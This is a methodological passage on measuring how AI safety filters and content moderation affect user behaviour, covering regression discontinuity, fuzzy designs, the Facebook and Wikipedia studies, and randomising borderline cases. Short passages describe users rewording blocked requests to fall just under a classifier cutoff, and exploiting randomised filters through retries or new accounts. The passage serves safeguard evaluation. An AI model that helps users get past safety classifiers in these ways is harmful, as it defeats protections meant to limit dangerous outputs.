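Under a fixed threshold, the propensity given the score is always 0 or 1, so double machine learning and causal forests have no comparable cases with and without the safeguard. Leaving the score out of the features would bring back confounding if the score predicts what users do. An analyst can still compare cases just above and below the cutoff, use a change in the rule, or ask the company to add some randomness to it.

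### Comparing cases on either side of the cutoff

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. A request that scores 0.51 should be much like one that scores 0.49, but a filter with a cutoff of 0.50 blocks only the first. Suppose each row of this table describes 1,000 conversations:

| Score | Filter | Users who continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.45 | Does not fire | 56% |
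| 0.45 to 0.50 | Does not fire | 54% |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | Fires | 42% |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | Fires | 40% |

The two middle rows differ by 12 points, but continuation also falls by 2 points per row on each side of the cutoff, regardless of the filter. To allow for this, the analyst fits a line to each side and extends both to 0.50, where they reach 53% and 43%. The estimated effect is therefore −10 points, with a standard error of about 3.5.

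Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, give the standard assumption that average outcomes with and without treatment both change continuously with the score, with no jump at the cutoff. This is much weaker than unconfoundedness, because hidden confounders don't bias the estimate as long as they don't jump at the cutoff either. The assumption would fail if the company also moved accounts to closer monitoring at a score of 0.50, and the estimate would then combine the effects of both safeguards.

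Users can also break the assumption by rewording blocked requests until they pass. Determined users would then cluster just below the cutoff, and users on either side of it would no longer be alike. The analyst should check for an unusual number of requests just below the cutoff and use only each user's first attempt.

Eckles and colleagues propose a different justification based on noise in the score. In their example, South African guidelines gave HIV patients immediate treatment if a count of immune cells fell below 350. Repeated blood tests on other patients showed that the count was noisy enough to make treatment nearly random close to the cutoff. Using only this noise, they estimated that immediate treatment raised the share of patients still in care a year later by 11 points (95% interval 1 to 21). Fitting lines on either side of the cutoff gave 16 points (8 to 25). A company could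 measure the noise in a classifier by scoring several paraphrases of each prompt, but this would work only if the wording that moves the score is unrelated to what the user does next.

Either way, the estimate describes requests that score about 0.50. In the example of 1,000 conversations, it might match neither the −2 points for low-risk conversations nor the −17 points for high-risk ones. Requests that score 0.99 probably come from people with different aims, and the log contains no such requests without the safeguard, so the analyst cannot observe what these people would do without it. The analyst can repeat the comparison within groups such as new and established accounts, but only requests near the cutoff count, so estimates for small groups are very imprecise.

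### When the cutoff does not decide everything

Sometimes crossing the cutoff makes the safeguard more likely but not certain. In the Jev experiment, the model itself refused three harmless prompts that the filter had let through, and a company may exempt verified users from a filter. Fuzzy regression discontinuity estimates the effect in such cases by dividing the jump in the outcome by the jump in the share of conversations treated. If the safeguard applies to 5% of conversations just below the cutoff and 80% just above it, and the continuation rate drops by 7.5 percentage points at the cutoff, the estimated effect is −7.5 / 0.75 = −10 percentage points.

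A fixed threshold can be used to estimate the safeguard's effect on conversations whose treatment depends on which side of the cutoff they fall. The estimate leaves out professionals who are exempt at any score, however many are in the log. It assumes that crossing the cutoff changes the outcome only through the safeguard and never makes the safeguard less likely.

### Deleting comments on Facebook

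*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) applied a fuzzy regression discontinuity design to 412 million Facebook comments by American adults. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cutoff. Above a higher cutoff, it deleted the comment and warned the user. User reports and other systems sometimes overrode the score.

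For each thread and each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 5 percentage points of a cutoff. They then counted later comments and later interventions, meaning comments that Facebook hid or deleted. The table shows the estimated effects of deletion, with 95% intervals:

| Group | Later interventions | Later comments |
|---|---|---|
| Threads with up to 20 comments | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
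| Longer threads | +2.27 (−3.02 to +7.56) | +43.2 (−83.0 to +169.4) |
| First offenders, 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| First offenders, 28 days | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) |
| Repeat offenders, 7 days | −0.11 (−0.19 to −0.03) | −3.4 (−8.4 to +1.6) |
| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −0.28 (−0.48 to −0.07) | −9.8 (−42.0 to +22.3) |

The effects in short threads are large relative to the averages for threads just below the cutoff, which were 1.5 later interventions and 27.7 later comments. Most of the drop in interventions remained when the researchers left out the author of the deleted comment, so deletion also seems to have made other people less likely to break the rules. An analysis of only the moderated users would not have measured this effect.

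Deletion had no detectable effect in longer threads, but this doesn't show that it works less well there, because the difference between the two groups is 3.2 interventions, with a standard error of about 2.7.

Among first offenders, deletion cut interventions over the next week by about half and comments by about a third, so these users also broke the rules less often per comment. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the effect on rule-breaking lasts while the effect on commenting fades. The lasting effect on rule-breaking is well supported, but the fading is less certain because the 28-day interval for comments easily includes the 7-day estimate of −4.6. Repeat offenders also received a 24-hour suspension, so comparing them with first offenders can't separate the effect of the suspension from differences between the two groups.

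The design passed the usual checks. Users did not bunch below the cutoffs, and their behavior before the scored comment did not jump at the cutoffs. Facebook hid comments that scored just below the deletion cutoff, so the study compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving comments alone. Hiding had no detectable effect at its own, lower cutoff. Neither result shows how people react when Facebook deletes an unmistakable threat that scores far above both cutoffs.

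### Three cutoffs on Wikipedia

An effect can differ greatly between cutoffs, even within one system. Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, studied a tool that flags Wikipedia edits for human moderators. The tool has three cutoffs, for edits that may have problems, are likely to have them, or are very likely to have them. The outcome was whether another editor undid the edit.

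The lowest flag raised the share of edits undone by about 2.4 percentage points in small language editions, but had almost no effect in medium and large ones. The highest flag raised the share by about 3.6 points in large editions, so an analyst who had studied only the lowest flag there would have wrongly concluded that moderators ignored the tool.

The highest flag had no detectable effect in small editions, but the sample there had only 14,976 edits, compared with 303,388 in large editions. The interval was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in large editions.

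### Rules with several inputs

A safeguard that uses both a classifier score and account history has a boundary running through many combinations of the two, so there is no single cutoff. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, show how to use the whole boundary. Their starting point is that an algorithm's decision depends only on its inputs, so among cases with identical inputs the decision is unrelated to anything hidden. The method works as follows:

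1. For each case, draw many random sets of inputs close to the real ones and run the algorithm on each.
2. Record the share of these runs in which the algorithm chooses treatment. This is the approximate propensity score.
3. Keep only cases whose score is strictly between 0 and 1, and compare treated with untreated cases while adjusting for it.

With one cutoff at 0.50 and draws within 0.05 of the real score, a request that scores 0.52 has an approximate propensity of 0.7, while one that scores 0.60 has an approximate propensity of 1 and is excluded from the estimate. Narita and Yata prove that, under mild conditions, the effect for a given kind of case can be identified from the data only if this propensity stays strictly between 0 and 1 as the draws get closer to the real inputs. An operator can therefore determine, before looking at any outcomes, which users' effects can be estimated from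 a log.

They applied the method to American hospitals that received COVID-19 relief money under a formula. In a simple regression, each extra $1 million was associated with 5.58 more hospitalized COVID-19 patients. When they used the approximate propensity score, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients. They concluded that the money had little or no effect.

This method requires running the company's rule on invented inputs, which outside researchers usually can't do. The inputs should be the scores that enter the final rule rather than the prompt text, because it is unclear what makes two prompts close to each other.

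Estimated effects are hard to compare between groups that have different thresholds. Suppose the rule blocks new accounts above a risk score of 0.4 and established ones above 0.7. The two estimates would then describe requests with different levels of risk, so a difference between them would not show that new users react differently to the same refusal.

### When the classifier changes

A change to the classifier allows a second comparison, because similar requests trigger the safeguard before the change but not after it. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic released a retrained biology classifier for Fable 5 that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology now mostly reach Fable 5, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. The 85% figure is the drop in how often the safeguard applies,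 not a measure of how users react to it.

A simple before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else changed and that the same kinds of users kept asking the same kinds of questions. Several other things did change in 2026:

- Fable 5 came back in July from its suspension, which followed American concerns about foreign military intelligence, according to The News International's *Anthropic rolls out Opus 5 AI model* (2026).
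- On 24 July, the fallback for biology requests changed from Opus 4.8 to the stronger Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Opus 5 also came close to Fable 5 at half the price, so some users probably switched to it.
- In September, Fable 5.1 arrived with different safeguards and an estimated 25% lower cost for typical work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

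The cleanest comparison is therefore between the two weeks before 7 August and the weeks from then until the September release. The mix of users may still have changed during this period. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and stopped some sessions mid-task. People who had given up asking about biology may have returned when they heard about the update.

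Anthropic could get a better estimate by running both classifiers on requests from both periods. Suppose that continuation rises from 50% before the update to 60% after it among requests that only the old classifier blocks, while it rises from 62% to 65% among health questions that both classifiers allow. If the two sets would otherwise have changed by the same amount, removing the fallback raised continuation by 7 points. As a check, the same calculation for requests that both classifiers block should give roughly zero, because their treatment did not change.

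This does not solve the problem of returning users. The analyst could keep only accounts that asked about biology in both periods, but their users may be the people fallbacks bothered least.

Among the requests that only the old classifier blocks, some were blocked and similar ones were not, so there is overlap. Double machine learning or a causal forest could then estimate separate effects for groups such as clinicians and students, if the dates of their requests are as good as random. Neither method could estimate effects for dual-use or harmful requests, which Fable 5 was meant to block throughout. How students respond to a better answer about a lab result is little evidence of how a virologist, or someone posing as one, would respond to looser safeguards.

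### Randomising borderline cases

Building randomness into the rule gives the most reliable comparison. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat describes this approach at Stripe, a payments company that blocks transactions its models classify as fraudulent. Adding some randomness to live decisions lets the company evaluate its current model and collect unbiased data to train the next one.

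*Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) studies randomising only the cases near the cutoff. For example, a filter might never fire when the classifier score is below 0.40, always fire above 0.60, and fire half the time in between. If the company logs the classifier version and the probability it used for each request, causal forests and double machine learning can use the true propensities instead of fitted ones. A poor outcome model then does not bias the doubly robust score for requests scoring between 0.40 and 0.60.

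Randomising a narrow band does little for precision. Owen and Varian assume evenly spread scores, treatment for half of all cases, and outcomes that follow a straight line with and without treatment. If a share Δ of cases is randomised, the design is

1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as efficient as regression discontinuity. That is 1.06 for a tenth of cases, 2.3 for half and 4 for all of them. The main benefit of a narrow band is that estimates within it don't depend on the lines being straight. For treatments that only a small share of cases receive, which is closer to most safeguards, they considered randomising just the second-highest tenth of scores. This cut the variance of the most important coefficient to about 60% of what regression discontinuity would give.

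The company should randomise once for each account and topic, rather than separately for each request. Otherwise, someone who resubmits a blocked request five times, with a 50% chance each time, has a 97% chance of getting through. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit randomised moderation. Keeping the result fixed prevents simple retries, but users could still try again from other accounts.

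Whether randomisation is acceptable depends mainly on how much harm one wrong answer could do. It seems reasonable for ordinary debugging questions, or for biology questions that a filter blocks only as a precaution. A more cautious company could apply the safeguard to a random sample of requests just below the cutoff, while still applying it to every request above. That would frustrate some legitimate users but let no additional dangerous requests through. Randomly assigning some borderline accounts to closer monitoring has the same advantage, but it reduces those users' privacy.

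The estimated effects would still apply only to requests in the band. Owen and Varian mention giving every case some chance of either treatment, with probabilities of ε, 0.5 and 1 − ε. That would create overlap everywhere, and it suits the customer loyalty schemes that partly motivated their work. But a company that let through 1% of 10,000 clearly dangerous requests would answer 100 of them. For such requests, it can safely randomise only between responses that withhold the answer, such as a flat refusal and a refusal that gives a reason. The company could then learn whether giving a reason makes people more likely to try again, but not what they would have done with an answer.
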